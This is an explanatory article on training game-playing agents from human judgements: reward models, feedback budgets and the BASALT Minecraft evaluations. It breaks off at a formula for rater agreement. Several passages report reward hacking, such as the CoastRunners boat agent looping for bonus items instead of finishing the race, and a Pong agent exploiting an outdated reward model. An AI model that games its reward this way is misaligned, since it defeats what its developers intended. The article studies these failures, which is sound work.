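# Training game agents on human feedback: its limits at scale, and automated and hybrid alternatives

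## How a game agent learns from judgements of its play

A game agent is an AI system that plays a video game or acts in a game-like 3D world. Developers usually train such agents on a score that the game supplies. When no score captures what they want, they can have people judge recordings of the agent's play, then train the agent towards the behaviour that people judged good. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most people know it from chatbots, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed its modern form on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

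### Rewards and fuzzy tasks

In the old table-tennis game Pong, an agent sees the screen and moves its paddle up or down, or leaves it where it is. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose each move. A trajectory records the screens the agent saw and the moves it made during one stretch of play. Reward is a number the agent receives as it plays, and in Pong the obvious choice is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The agent plays many rallies, and the algorithm raises the probability of moves that tended to come before high total reward and lowers the probability of other moves.

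Training an agent on the score works in Pong because a high score is very nearly what a developer wants. In other games, an agent can score well without doing what the developer wants. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which found that it could circle forever collecting bonus items and never finish the race. They attribute this to the algorithm treating the reward as a complete description of what the designer wants in every possible situation, when it is only one piece of evidence.

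Some tasks have no sensible score. Shah and colleagues wrote four of these in the building game Minecraft for a research competition, BASALT. One is to "create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it". The agent starts among steep hills with two buckets of water and a snowball, and takes the picture by throwing the snowball. People then judge whether there is a waterfall and how good the picture looks. A programmer could probably automate the first judgement by counting blocks of falling water, but the second is much harder to automate. Code that rewards water in the frame will also reward a close-up of a wet rock, and each fix leaves some other ugly picture that scores well.

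A task of this sort, which people can describe and judge but for which nobody knows a reliable scoring rule, is called a fuzzy task. A task can be difficult without being fuzzy. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset paper built on the same Minecraft tasks, compares them with making a diamond shovel, which takes a long chain of mining and crafting but has a concrete reward. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, describe four AI agents that killed Minecraft's final monster, the Ender Dragon, after about 27 hours of play. Killing the dragon takes far longer than making a waterfall, but the game automatically records the dragon's death and has no code to detect whether a picture is scenic.

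Agents are no longer as weak as they were in 2021, but defining "success" for an arbitrary task is still a problem. *SIMA 2* (2025), a paper on a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in many 3D games, describes this as an immediate problem for any agent that is to improve through its own practice in open worlds.

### From copied play to a first set of judgements

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) sets out the procedure as a protocol, and its stages are still usually followed in the same order. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes carrying out most of these stages in Bleeding Edge, a commercial console game, where the contribution of each stage is easy to see. Players start on a small island and run for about ten seconds to one of three jump pads, which throw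 them onto the main map. The researchers wanted an agent that always took the pad they chose.

Training starts with behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict which buttons a person pressed at each moment of recorded play. Jelley and colleagues trained an agent this way on 9,875 hours of recordings. It reached one of three pads in 56% of attempts, while an agent pressing buttons at random never reached any. Further training on 300 selected successful runs raised the figure to 89%. But the agent spread its runs over all three pads, because the people in the recordings had done so. Cloning copies whatever people do, including the play of novices and vandals. Ibarz and colleagues point out that it also cannot make an agent much better than the people it copies.

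The cloned agent then plays, and the developers store the trajectories. From these they draw pairs of clips, often only a second or two long, and show each pair to a person, who picks the clip closer to the goal or calls them equal. If the person can't compare the two, the developers discard the pair. Starting with a cloned agent helps because clips of an agent that only stumbles about give the person little to judge. In the waterfall task, for example, a person can say much more about two clips of an agent emptying a bucket over a cliff than about two clips of an agent staring at the ground.

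### Fitting a reward model

Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of play, and nobody can judge all of it. So the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the judgements, and let it stand in for the people. The usual link between its output and a person's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write U(A) for the utility that the network assigns to trajectory A, in most versions the sum of the rewards it predicts at each moment. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

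P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

If A and B have equal utility, the model predicts that people will prefer A 50% of the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the prediction is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%. Elo chess ratings use the same idea, and a utility difference of 1 corresponds to roughly 174 Elo points.

Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded judgements as well as they can. For one comparison the misfit, or cross-entropy loss, is

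Loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

where y is 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if the person preferred B, and ½ for a tie. The total loss adds this up over all the comparisons. With P at 0.73, a person who picks A adds a loss of 0.31, and a person who picks B adds 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the utility difference is simply P − y, so the expected answer pushes the difference with a force of 0.27 and the surprising one pushes it the other way with a force of 0.73.

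Only differences in utility enter the formula, so adding ten to every utility doesn't change the predictions. If the judgements never contradict one another, the network can also keep lowering its loss by moving the utilities further apart without limit. Jelley and colleagues therefore penalised very large values, then rescaled the output to between 0 and 1 before using it as a reward.

The formula implies that raters err often when two clips are close in quality and almost never when they are far apart, but a bored or distracted rater can press the wrong button at any time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% above to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

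More recently, *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) questioned whether adding up the rewards within a clip captures what people prefer. In its example, the agent is on average equally far from its goal in two clips, but is approaching it in one and walking away in the other. People prefer the clip where it approaches, and a sum of rewards may miss the difference. The paper's formula therefore adds an estimate of how well the agent would do from the end of the clip onwards. Its algorithm also trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. This doesn't reduce the need for human raters, because the algorithm needs several judgements of the same pair to estimate how often people prefer one clip to the other.

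### Training against the reward model

Once the reward model is trained, the rest looks like ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent plays, the reward model scores the play, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to favour behaviour that scored well. In the Bleeding Edge experiment, the agent learned to go consistently to the left-hand pad after 9,600 attempts, about a day of play in real time. A simple ranking rule, not people, made the judgements, so the result shows that the method works when the judgements are free of noise.

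After the same day of training, the agent reached the right-hand pad only about 40% of the time. Jelley and colleagues found that before this stage it had almost never reached that pad from the starting points on the right-hand side, which made up half the total. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs, so they got round the problem by first cloning the fifth of the agent's own trajectories that the reward model scored highest, and then continuing as before.

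The reward model goes out of date as the policy changes, because it was trained on judgements of early, clumsy play and must now score behaviour that no person has judged. In one of the 2017 Atari runs, a Pong agent whose judgements all came from the start of training learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The remedy is to keep collecting judgements during training. Developers sample clips from the current policy, have people label them, update the reward model and train the agent again. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) call such feedback "expensive, dynamic, and *local*", meaning that it is useful only for policies similar to the one that produced the play. They worked in the Playhouse, a simulated house where a person gives an agent instructions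 in plain language. They ran two full rounds on an instruction to build a tower, with 55,000 recorded episodes in the first and 66,000 new ones in the second. The agent improved in each round and ended with a better score than human players.

### Kinds of feedback

Comparisons became the standard form of feedback because people give them more consistently than scores. A rater who would hesitate between six and seven out of ten can often say at once which of two clips is better. But each answer carries little information, and the two clips must be alike enough to compare. In the Playhouse they often were not, because two five-minute episodes might differ in the room, the conversation and the task. Abramson and colleagues likened the choice to one between apples and oranges.

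A person can rate a single trajectory on its own, with a number or a plain "success" or "failure", but then has nothing to measure it against. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is then up to the rater alone to keep the ratings consistent. A waterfall rated four stars in the morning may get three after the rater has seen twenty better ones.

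Abramson and colleagues had raters watch one recording at a time and mark the moments at which the agent made progress or slipped back, on average 14 marks in five minutes. If a positive mark falls between two moments, the procedure counts the later moment as preferred to the earlier one, and a negative mark reverses the order. Each mark yields comparisons within a single trajectory, so the Bradley–Terry formula applies as before. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility since the previous step. The researchers acknowledge that people mark what is easy to see. An agent trained this way may therefore avoid a step that looks like a setback even when the goal requires it, such as knocking down a crooked tower to start again.

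Demonstrations are recordings of people doing the task themselves, which behavioural cloning trains an agent to imitate. They carry far more information per minute than any judgement, but the person has to be able to play, whereas a judge only has to recognise good play. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Developers tend to combine the two, using demonstrations to get the agent started and judgements to refine it.

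### Training, evaluation and the shortage of raters

People also have to judge the finished agent. The reward model cannot do this, because the policy was trained to maximize its score, and a rising score may mean either better play or play that the model overrates. Scripted tests can also mislead. In the Playhouse, agents trained on hand-coded rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly when people gave them instructions. Abramson and colleagues therefore had people mark the agents' attempts at 162 fixed scenarios and play with the agents live. In live play, the agent trained on human feedback succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the rate for human players in the same role.

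A careful study separates the judgements used to train an agent from those used only to evaluate it. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the 2022 round of BASALT, contractors supplied at most ten hours of feedback when the organisers retrained a finalist's agents, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, later compared the results. Both uses still draw on the same limited supply of people who can judge play, so time spent on evaluation is unavailable for training. Separating the judgements also doesn't remove a bias that raters share. If raters in general overrate sunsets, the agent will learn to photograph sunsets and will score well in the evaluation.

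Copies of a game can run side by side, so a second machine doubles the amount of play. This holds even for modern console games, which often have to run in real time and so are slower and more expensive to play than Atari games. Adding machines does not speed up human judgement. A person watching at normal speed needs an hour to watch an hour of play, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits of information per person per hour. The Playhouse raters marked up 364,690 five-minute episodes, about 30,000 hours of recordings, all from one simulated house. Shorter clips save time where a second or two is enough to judge by, but the scenic picture comes at the end of a long walk, and a two-second clip cannot show whether the agent chose a good hill.

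## Estimating and reducing the amount of human feedback

Before hiring anyone, a developer can estimate how many hours people will spend judging play. If raters make pairwise comparisons, the labelling budget is

hours = tasks × comparisons per task × ratings per comparison × minutes per rating ÷ 60

Raters disagree, so a developer may ask several people to judge the same pair, which produces more ratings than comparisons. The minutes per rating depend mainly on how much play the rater has to watch. Each task needs comparisons from every round of training, because judgements of an early policy are little help in training the reward model to score a later policy's play.

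The developer knows the number of tasks and can time a few raters. The number of comparisons is harder to guess, but a pilot helps. The developer collects a few hundred judgements and sets 200 aside for testing, then trains the reward model on 50, 100 and then 200 of the rest, checking each time how many of the held-out judgements it predicts correctly. Once accuracy stops rising, more labels of the same play are probably not worth buying. With 200 test pairs, a measured accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so a gain of a point or two may be chance. The pilot gives only a minimum number of comparisons, because it covers only the current policy's play.

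### Short clips of Atari games

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that the total amount of human feedback could be small. For each of seven Atari games, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared 5,500 pairs of clips. The clips lasted one or two seconds and an average answer took three to five seconds, so each game needed about five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the day of computing that trained the agent. They concluded that cutting the number of labels further would bring little benefit.

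That conclusion holds only where a second or two of play is enough for a rater to judge. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Above a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true. Longer clips helped the reward model more per clip but less per frame.

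They also had to spread the labels over the training run, because the agent kept changing. They requested labels at a rate inversely proportional to the amount of play so far, so each doubling of the training run required about the same number of new labels. For example, going from one million steps to two million required about as many as going from ten million to twenty million. The schedule assumes that the agent changes quickly at first and slowly later, which is plausible for Pong but less so for an agent that keeps meeting new situations.

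To measure the effect of human error, the researchers repeated the experiments with a synthetic rater, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. On most of the games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones, which is 40% fewer. The researchers suggest that human labels were less effective because of mistakes, differences between contractors working on the same run, and contractors working in bursts, which concentrated their labels in one phase of training. The 40% figure is rough because the researchers trained only one agent per game on human labels but averaged three for the synthetic ones.

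In two games the human labels gave quite different results from the synthetic ones. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent did better than one trained on the real score. Human labels also helped with a simulated four-legged robot, where the researchers had told the contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright. A synthetic rater that copies an existing score doesn't reproduce the errors people make or the useful hints they give.

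### Five-minute episodes in the Playhouse

Five years later, DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* needed far more feedback. Raters placed 5,104,000 marks of progress or failure on 364,690 recorded episodes. Most episodes had one rater, and the average was 1.2.

If every rater had watched every assigned episode at normal speed, the viewing alone would have taken about 36,500 hours. The actual time may be much lower, because raters could skim recordings by moving the mouse. But the budget formula omits the time people spend producing the episodes. An Atari agent plays by itself, whereas a Playhouse episode occupies a person for five minutes before any rater sees it. Some episodes occupied two people, because a second person watched the agent and took over the controls when it failed.

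The researchers got many comparisons from each mark by using a model which they call the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model. The network trains on every pair of moments whose intervening marks are all positive or all negative. The procedure skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them. If there are no marks between two moments, a small penalty pulls their utilities together.

Suppose an episode contains 100 moments and a rater places one positive mark halfway through. Pairing each of the 50 moments before the mark with each of the 50 after it gives 2,500 pairs, and the network trains on all of them. These pairs contain only one human judgement, so a misplaced mark affects all 2,500.

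The researchers also made some labels without any rater. For about a third of the episodes, they replaced the instruction or the agent's spoken answer with one from another episode. A recording of an agent lifting a toy boat is almost certainly a failure if the instruction was to count the chairs. This teaches the reward model to attend to the instruction, though it can't teach the difference between a good tower and a poor one.

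The agent trained with this reward model came close to human players in live interactions, at 92% or 93% of their success rate (the paper gives both figures). In this setting, neither hand-coded rewards nor a larger network could replace human feedback. Agents trained on hand-coded rewards did badly with people, presumably because they could not handle the variety of people's requests. A cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters but no human feedback also scored below the smaller agent trained with it.

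Labels went out of date here too. The researchers trained the second tower-building reward model on all 121,000 episodes from both rounds. If these episodes also lasted five minutes, they amount to about 10,000 hours of play for one family of instructions. The second round was larger than the first, whereas the rate of labelling in the Atari schedule falls steadily.

### A budget for ten fuzzy tasks

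Now suppose a developer wants an agent that can do ten tasks like the waterfall and plans 3,000 comparisons for each, with five people judging every pair. In the BASALT competition, raters took 5.4 minutes per comparison. The total is

10 × 3,000 × 5 × 5.4 = 810,000 minutes, or 13,500 hours.

That is about seven years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, it costs $202,500, excluding the labour platform's fees. The table changes one assumption at a time.

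| Assumption | Hours | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 13,500 | $202,500 |
| One rating per comparison | 2,700 | $40,500 |
| Half the time per rating | 6,750 | $101,250 |
| Thirty tasks | 40,500 | $607,500 |
| Two more rounds of 1,000 comparisons per task | 22,500 | $337,500 |

If each answer took four seconds, as in the Atari experiments, and one person judged each pair, the same 30,000 comparisons would take 33 hours and cost $500. The starting budget is about 400 times larger because each rating takes 81 times as long and each pair is rated five times.

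Repeated ratings of the same pair are the easiest feedback to cut. If each rater is right 70% of the time and raters err independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. For the same money, the developer could collect single ratings on five times as many pairs. The reward model fits all the ratings at once, so scattered errors partly cancel out, and the extra pairs cover more kinds of play. Single ratings are therefore probably better for training, and the Playhouse average of 1.2 raters is close to that. The developer still needs some repeated ratings to measure how often raters disagree.

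The number of tasks matters less if the tasks share a reward model, whereas the formula counts the feedback for each task separately. The Playhouse reward model took the instruction as input along with the images, so a judgement about lifting a boat could also help it recognise the lifting of a chair. It is an open question how much feedback ten Minecraft tasks could share in this way, but a pilot on two or three of them would give some idea.

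### Starting from the agent's own network

A reward model that starts from random weights must learn from the judgements both how to interpret the screen and which outcomes people like. Learning to interpret the screen takes far more data, and the cloned agent has already learned to do it. Jelley and colleagues therefore passed recordings from Bleeding Edge through the agent's network, left that network unchanged, and trained only a small network on its output. Trained on about 100 comparisons, this reward model correctly predicted more than 90% of preferences on unseen runs. The researchers estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in less than an hour.

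For comparison, the researchers trained a similar reward model on a random projection of the pixels. It did worse at every number of comparisons, and its accuracy varied widely between attempts. When the goal was the right-hand jump pad, its accuracy fell as the comparisons increased, to about 20%, much worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that it had learned to reward short runs from one starting point, because 84% of the successful runs to that pad began there. More labels can make a reward model worse if the recordings contain a misleading pattern like this and the model can't distinguish it from the goal.

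The 100 comparisons came from a rule that ranked the runs by the pad they reached and then by speed. The researchers took every possible pair from the ranking. Fifteen runs give 105 pairs, so 100 comparisons can come from only about fifteen runs of roughly ten seconds each. A person could rank fifteen runs with about 45 comparisons and let a computer fill in the rest. But the rule never made a mistake and the task was very clear, so there is little reason to expect 100 comparisons to be enough for a task like scenic waterfalls.

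Ranking several trajectories at once would save time with human raters too. Jelley and colleagues point out that chatbot developers already collect feedback this way. Ranking five trajectories gives ten pairwise comparisons, which they count as two bits of information per trajectory watched, against half a bit when the rater sees only a pair, so they conclude that ranking is four times as efficient. This overstates the gain because the ten comparisons are not independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Five trajectories can be ordered in 120 ways, so a ranking provides 6.9 bits, or about 1.4 per trajectory. That makes ranking a little under three times as efficient, before allowing for the extra mistakes people make when comparing five recordings from memory. With five-minute recordings, those mistakes could cancel much of the gain.

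Preference fine-tuning, in which the agent clones its own best-scored runs before reinforcement learning, gets more use out of labels the developer already has. It improved the later reinforcement learning with every reward model that Jelley and colleagues tried, from those trained on 100 comparisons to those trained on 500,000. With it, the agent learned to reach even the right-hand pad almost every time within the same day of play. It directly saves game time, and it may also save labels in later rounds, since raters learn little from watching clips in which the agent never does what they want. All of these results come from preferences generated by rules, not by human raters.

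### Making each answer go further

An agent without recordings of human play can't start from cloning, and its first clips show little except twitching. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) let such an agent explore on its own before asking anyone for feedback. During this stage, the agent earns reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already met. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current situation and one of its nearest neighbours among the stored ones. The first clips that raters see then show varied movement, which gives them different behaviours to compare.

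Many algorithms discard a trajectory after learning from it once, partly because its rewards come from an outdated reward model. Lee and colleagues instead stored every trajectory and recalculated all the rewards each time the reward model changed, so the agent could keep learning from old play. On three simulated walking tasks, 1,400 answers were enough for their agent to match one trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers.

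A program gave those answers, preferring whichever clip had the higher true reward. In a few demonstrations the researchers judged the clips themselves, and in one of these they taught a one-legged simulated robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues, also judging the clips themselves, had needed 900 to teach the same kind of robot a series of backflips. The apparent 18-fold saving is uncertain because nobody compared the two sets of flips by a common standard, and each was a single demonstration by people who knew their algorithm well.

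*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) builds on this method by letting the reward model supply some of its own labels. If the model predicts with at least 99% confidence (99.9% on some tasks) which of two unlabelled clips a rater would prefer, SURF trains it on that prediction as if it were a rater's answer. Lowering the threshold to 95% hurt performance. SURF also crops the clips at random and keeps the label, on the assumption that a rater would still prefer the same clip with a few frames missing from each.

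On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match the performance of training on the true reward. PEBBLE had needed 2,500, according to the PEBBLE paper. If that saving carried over to the ten fuzzy tasks, it would cut the budget from 13,500 hours to 2,160, and the cost to $32,400.

There are two reasons to doubt that it would. First, all the labels in the SURF experiments came from a program that never made mistakes. A reward model trained on inconsistent human answers may make confident but wrong predictions, and training on those predictions would strengthen the error. Second, cropping is risky for tasks that people judge by their result. Removing a few frames from a clip of a walking robot changes little, but cropping the end of a waterfall clip can remove the picture that the rater was judging, and the label would then be attached to footage of the agent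 walking uphill.

### Asking only about uncertain pairs

Another way to save labels is to avoid questions whose answers the reward model can already predict. If it gives A a 99% chance of beating B, a rater's answer will almost certainly add nothing. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the same judgements. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent raters the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, the agent performed worse with this method than with randomly chosen pairs.

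Lee and colleagues, also using a scripted rater, tested the same method and a simpler one that picks the pairs the reward model puts closest to 50–50. Both beat random choice on a four-legged walking robot, but neither helped on two easier robots. They note that Ibarz and colleagues had seen something similar in Atari.

Part of the trouble may be that uncertainty has two sources. A prediction of 50% can mean that the reward model was not trained on anything like the two clips, in which case a person's answer is valuable, or that the clips are about equally good, in which case a person can only guess or call it a tie. Disagreement among several models points more towards unfamiliar clips, while agreement on 50% points more towards a real tie. This matters less with a scripted rater, which can detect differences in reward too small for a person to see. With people, a method that selects close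 calls will also select the pairs that take longest to judge, so the reduction in comparisons may overstate the reduction in hours.

For a first budget, it seems safest to assume that active querying saves no feedback, and to test it against random selection in the pilot. The uncertainty estimates may still help decide which comparisons go to people and which to an AI judge.

### Training a stand-in for one person

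In all of these methods, a person looks at recordings after the play is over. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) had people watch the agent live. Fifty adults with no training in the method each spent ten minutes on a game, moving the mouse over a window to rate the agent continuously. The system shifted these ratings by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the reward from the game. Meanwhile, a second network learned to predict the person's rating from the screen and the agent's actions. After ten minutes the person stopped, and the network supplied the ratings for another ten.

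The three games were bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and chasing an opponent through a maze. Human feedback made little difference in bowling. In the maze games, the agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without a human trainer, and they matched that algorithm's performance in half the time. These results come from an unusually large number of real trainers, since most earlier experiments with live feedback had used fewer than ten.

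The evidence for the stand-in itself is weaker. Zhang and colleagues checked its ratings by looking at examples from new trajectories, but did not measure how often it agreed with the person. The agent also learned from the game's own reward, so some of the later improvement would probably have happened without any ratings. A fuzzy task has no such reward, so the stand-in would have to guide the agent alone. The stand-in is a reward model, and like other reward models it goes out of date once the agent starts to behave differently.

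Trainers also differed in how well they trained agents. Zhang and colleagues gave each person six short tests of reaction time, spatial reasoning and similar abilities, and the 15 who scored highest trained better agents on average. The strength of the link is unclear because the paper reports a correlation coefficient of 7.522, and a correlation can't exceed 1. If the difference is real, ten minutes of feedback from one person may improve an agent much more than ten minutes from another, which a budget in hours doesn't account for.

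### Learning from a player's ordinary actions

People also show what they want while they play. For example, a player who lays out a rectangle of stone shows an observer where the walls will go, without judging anything. Assistance games use this information. The player and an AI assistant act in the same world and share the same reward, but only the player knows the goal, so the assistant has to infer it from the player's actions.

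*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) built a game of this kind in a simplified Minecraft. The player sees the blueprint of a house and the assistant does not. The world is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, yet it allows more than 10^400 goals. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so wrongly loses 1.

The assistant's network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate the probability that each type of block belongs at each location, and to predict the player's next action. The assistant then searches ahead through sequences of actions, much as the chess and Go program AlphaZero does, and picks the one with the best expected result. If the network gives a 70% chance that an empty location should hold a plank, placing one gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40%, placing one loses 0.2 points on average, so it is better for the assistant to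 work elsewhere until the player has revealed more.

Training takes far more play than people could provide, so the researchers needed a simulated player. They recorded 18 episodes of five people building houses, alone in half the episodes and with an experienced player's help in the other half. A simulated player trained purely to maximize reward was much too good, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. One trained only to imitate the recordings was too slow, finishing 9%. A combination of the two, which plans ahead but favours moves that people tend to make, finished 26%, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

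With this simulated player, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the player's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant cloned from the recordings of the human helper cut them only to 241. Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant. On a scale of one to five, they rated the new assistant's help at 3.1, the cloned assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when building alone. They were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant then removed others like them.

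Eighteen episodes is far less human data than the Playhouse used, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test their assistant against one trained on human judgements, so their experiment doesn't measure how many labels the method saves. They thought raters would struggle to judge the assistant's actions one at a time, because more than half are movements and it is hard to say whether a step left helps more than a step up.

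The method also needs many finished goals and an exact way to measure the distance to each, which a fuzzy task lacks. During training, the reward came from comparing the world with a blueprint, and the blueprints came from houses that people had built for an earlier study. Developers can therefore do without human judgements of play here. A request for a scenic waterfall has no single blueprint, and counting the blocks that differ from one stored example would penalise every other good waterfall.

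## Collecting crowdworkers' judgements and finding their errors

For a task like the scenic waterfall, a developer still has to ask people which attempt is better. These people are often crowdworkers paid per answer, and some answer carelessly. BASALT, the Minecraft competition that set this task, is a useful case because its organisers used a few contractors for the evaluation in 2021 and crowdworkers in 2022, then released the crowdworkers' answers.

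### The BASALT evaluations

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition with four Minecraft tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall, pen a pair of farm animals, and build a house that suits its village. Ten teams submitted agents for all four. For each comparison, the organisers picked two agents, a task and a starting point in a Minecraft world, then showed the two recordings to a contractor, who decided which agent had done better. The organisers collected thousands of comparisons before the ranking stabilised, and they thank eight raters by name.

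According to Milani and colleagues, the contractors answered "draw" 80% of the time. Some of those draws were probably correct, since no team made much progress on building the house, and a rater who watches two agents wander about without building anything has no reason to prefer either. But so many draws left little information for ranking the teams. The top three had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that they would finish in a different order in a second evaluation. A public leaderboard during the competition, based on fewer ratings, had ranked the teams completely differently.

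In 2022 the organisers moved to Amazon Mechanical Turk. To see the job, a worker needed 10,000 accepted tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 99%. The worker then took a short Minecraft quiz, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player and what a bed is for. To pass, they had to get 65% of the tick-boxes right. Ticking at random would get about half right, so the quiz kept out people who had never played Minecraft but did not test whether workers were good judges.

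The form showed two recordings side by side. For the waterfall task, workers first answered whether each player had created a waterfall and ended the video looking at it. They then judged which player chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human. Finally, they chose the better player overall, or a draw, and justified the choice in at least 100 characters. One worker explained that the left player "went AFK" (away from keyboard), meaning that it stood still. Another preferred the right-hand player because it could at least find its way around, although it had not finished the task. A player in this dataset can therefore win without completing the task.

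The organisers read the justifications and removed 417 answers, about one in eight, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 valid comparisons from 65 workers, who spent 273 hours in total, or 5.4 minutes per comparison. The organisers had expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, aiming for $15 an hour, so the workers earned over $40 an hour. *BEDD*, the paper that released the data, reports a total cost of $14,849, or $4.87 per valid comparison. At that price, the 150,000 ratings in the budget for ten fuzzy tasks would cost about $730,000 instead of $202,500. Timing a few raters before setting the price would have saved much of the difference.

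| Task | Valid comparisons | Draws | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 722 | 28% | 5.0 |
| Make a waterfall | 682 | 31% | 4.9 |
| Pen two animals | 914 | 44% | 5.3 |
| Build a village house | 731 | 44% | 6.3 |

The organisers collected extra answers for the animal pen and the house because the draws did little to separate the agents. Overall, 37% of answers were draws, down from 80%, but Milani and colleagues caution that the drop may come from the change of platform. The agents had changed too, since most 2022 entrants built on a network that could already walk around Minecraft, so the raters had more to compare. The 2022 recordings also included two expert human players and an agent that pressed buttons at random, all of which are easy to tell from an ordinary entry. The 2021 leaderboard lists no expert humans or random agent. A low draw rate also isn't evidence that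 workers took care, because a worker who clicks "left" every time never reports a draw.

The random agent is a better check. It had the lowest score in the published leaderboard on all four tasks, and the two experts had the highest. If it had scored in the middle, the answers would have been mostly noise. *BEDD* also recommends looking at the random agent's score on each question in the form. It should do badly on everything except avoiding harm, since an agent that achieves nothing seldom damages the village. The check is coarse, though, because raters who can tell random play from purposeful play may still be unable to tell the second-best agent from the third.

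### From comparisons to a ranking

The organisers turned the wins, losses and draws into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft uses for online games. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), by the team that came second in 2022, describes the result as similar to an Elo rating. The main difference is that TrueSkill keeps both an estimate of each agent's skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ.

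TrueSkill assumes that an agent's performance in any one attempt is its skill plus some random noise, and that the better performance wins. Leaving draws aside, the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(2β² + σA² + σB²))

where β is the size of the noise and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The curve has nearly the same shape as the Bradley–Terry formula. The more uncertain either skill is, the closer the prediction moves to 50%.

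The usual starting values are μ = 25, σ = 8.3 and β = 4.2. Suppose a new agent with these values beats a baseline also rated 25, whose uncertainty has fallen to 0.7 after many comparisons. The new agent's rating rises by 5.4 points and its uncertainty falls to 6.3, while the baseline's rating falls by only 0.04. Nearly all of the change is in the less certain rating. A draw is evidence that the two performances were close, and it pulls the ratings together, but it helps very little in ordering two agents whose ratings are already similar.

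In 2022, the website also used the uncertainty to choose the next comparison. Each time a worker opened the form, it picked a task at random and then the pair of agents whose comparison would reduce the uncertainty most. In 2021, an agent's final uncertainty was typically about 0.7. The difference between two such agents has an uncertainty of √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1.0, so one could easily lead the other by a point through luck.

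To combine the tasks, the organisers subtracted each task's average rating from each agent's rating and divided by the standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was smaller than 1. Without that minimum, a task on which three agents had ratings of 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1 would count for as much as one on which they had 20, 25 and 30. The resulting scores only have meaning within one group of agents, so the 2022 winner's 0.73 can't be compared with the 2021 winner's 0.67. Researchers can still compare a new agent with the 2022 agents by adding it to that group, because *BEDD* includes the recordings and answers for all 17 of its agents.

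TrueSkill treats every answer as independent evidence. If one worker judges 300 pairs and always favours the player who moves faster, TrueSkill counts 300 observations and computes a small uncertainty. This matters for the 2022 data, in which about ten workers gave more than 100 answers each and the most active gave 10% of the total.

### Agreement corrected for chance

One way to find unreliable raters is to show the same pair to two people and see how often they agree. But two people who never look at the screen will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

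κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

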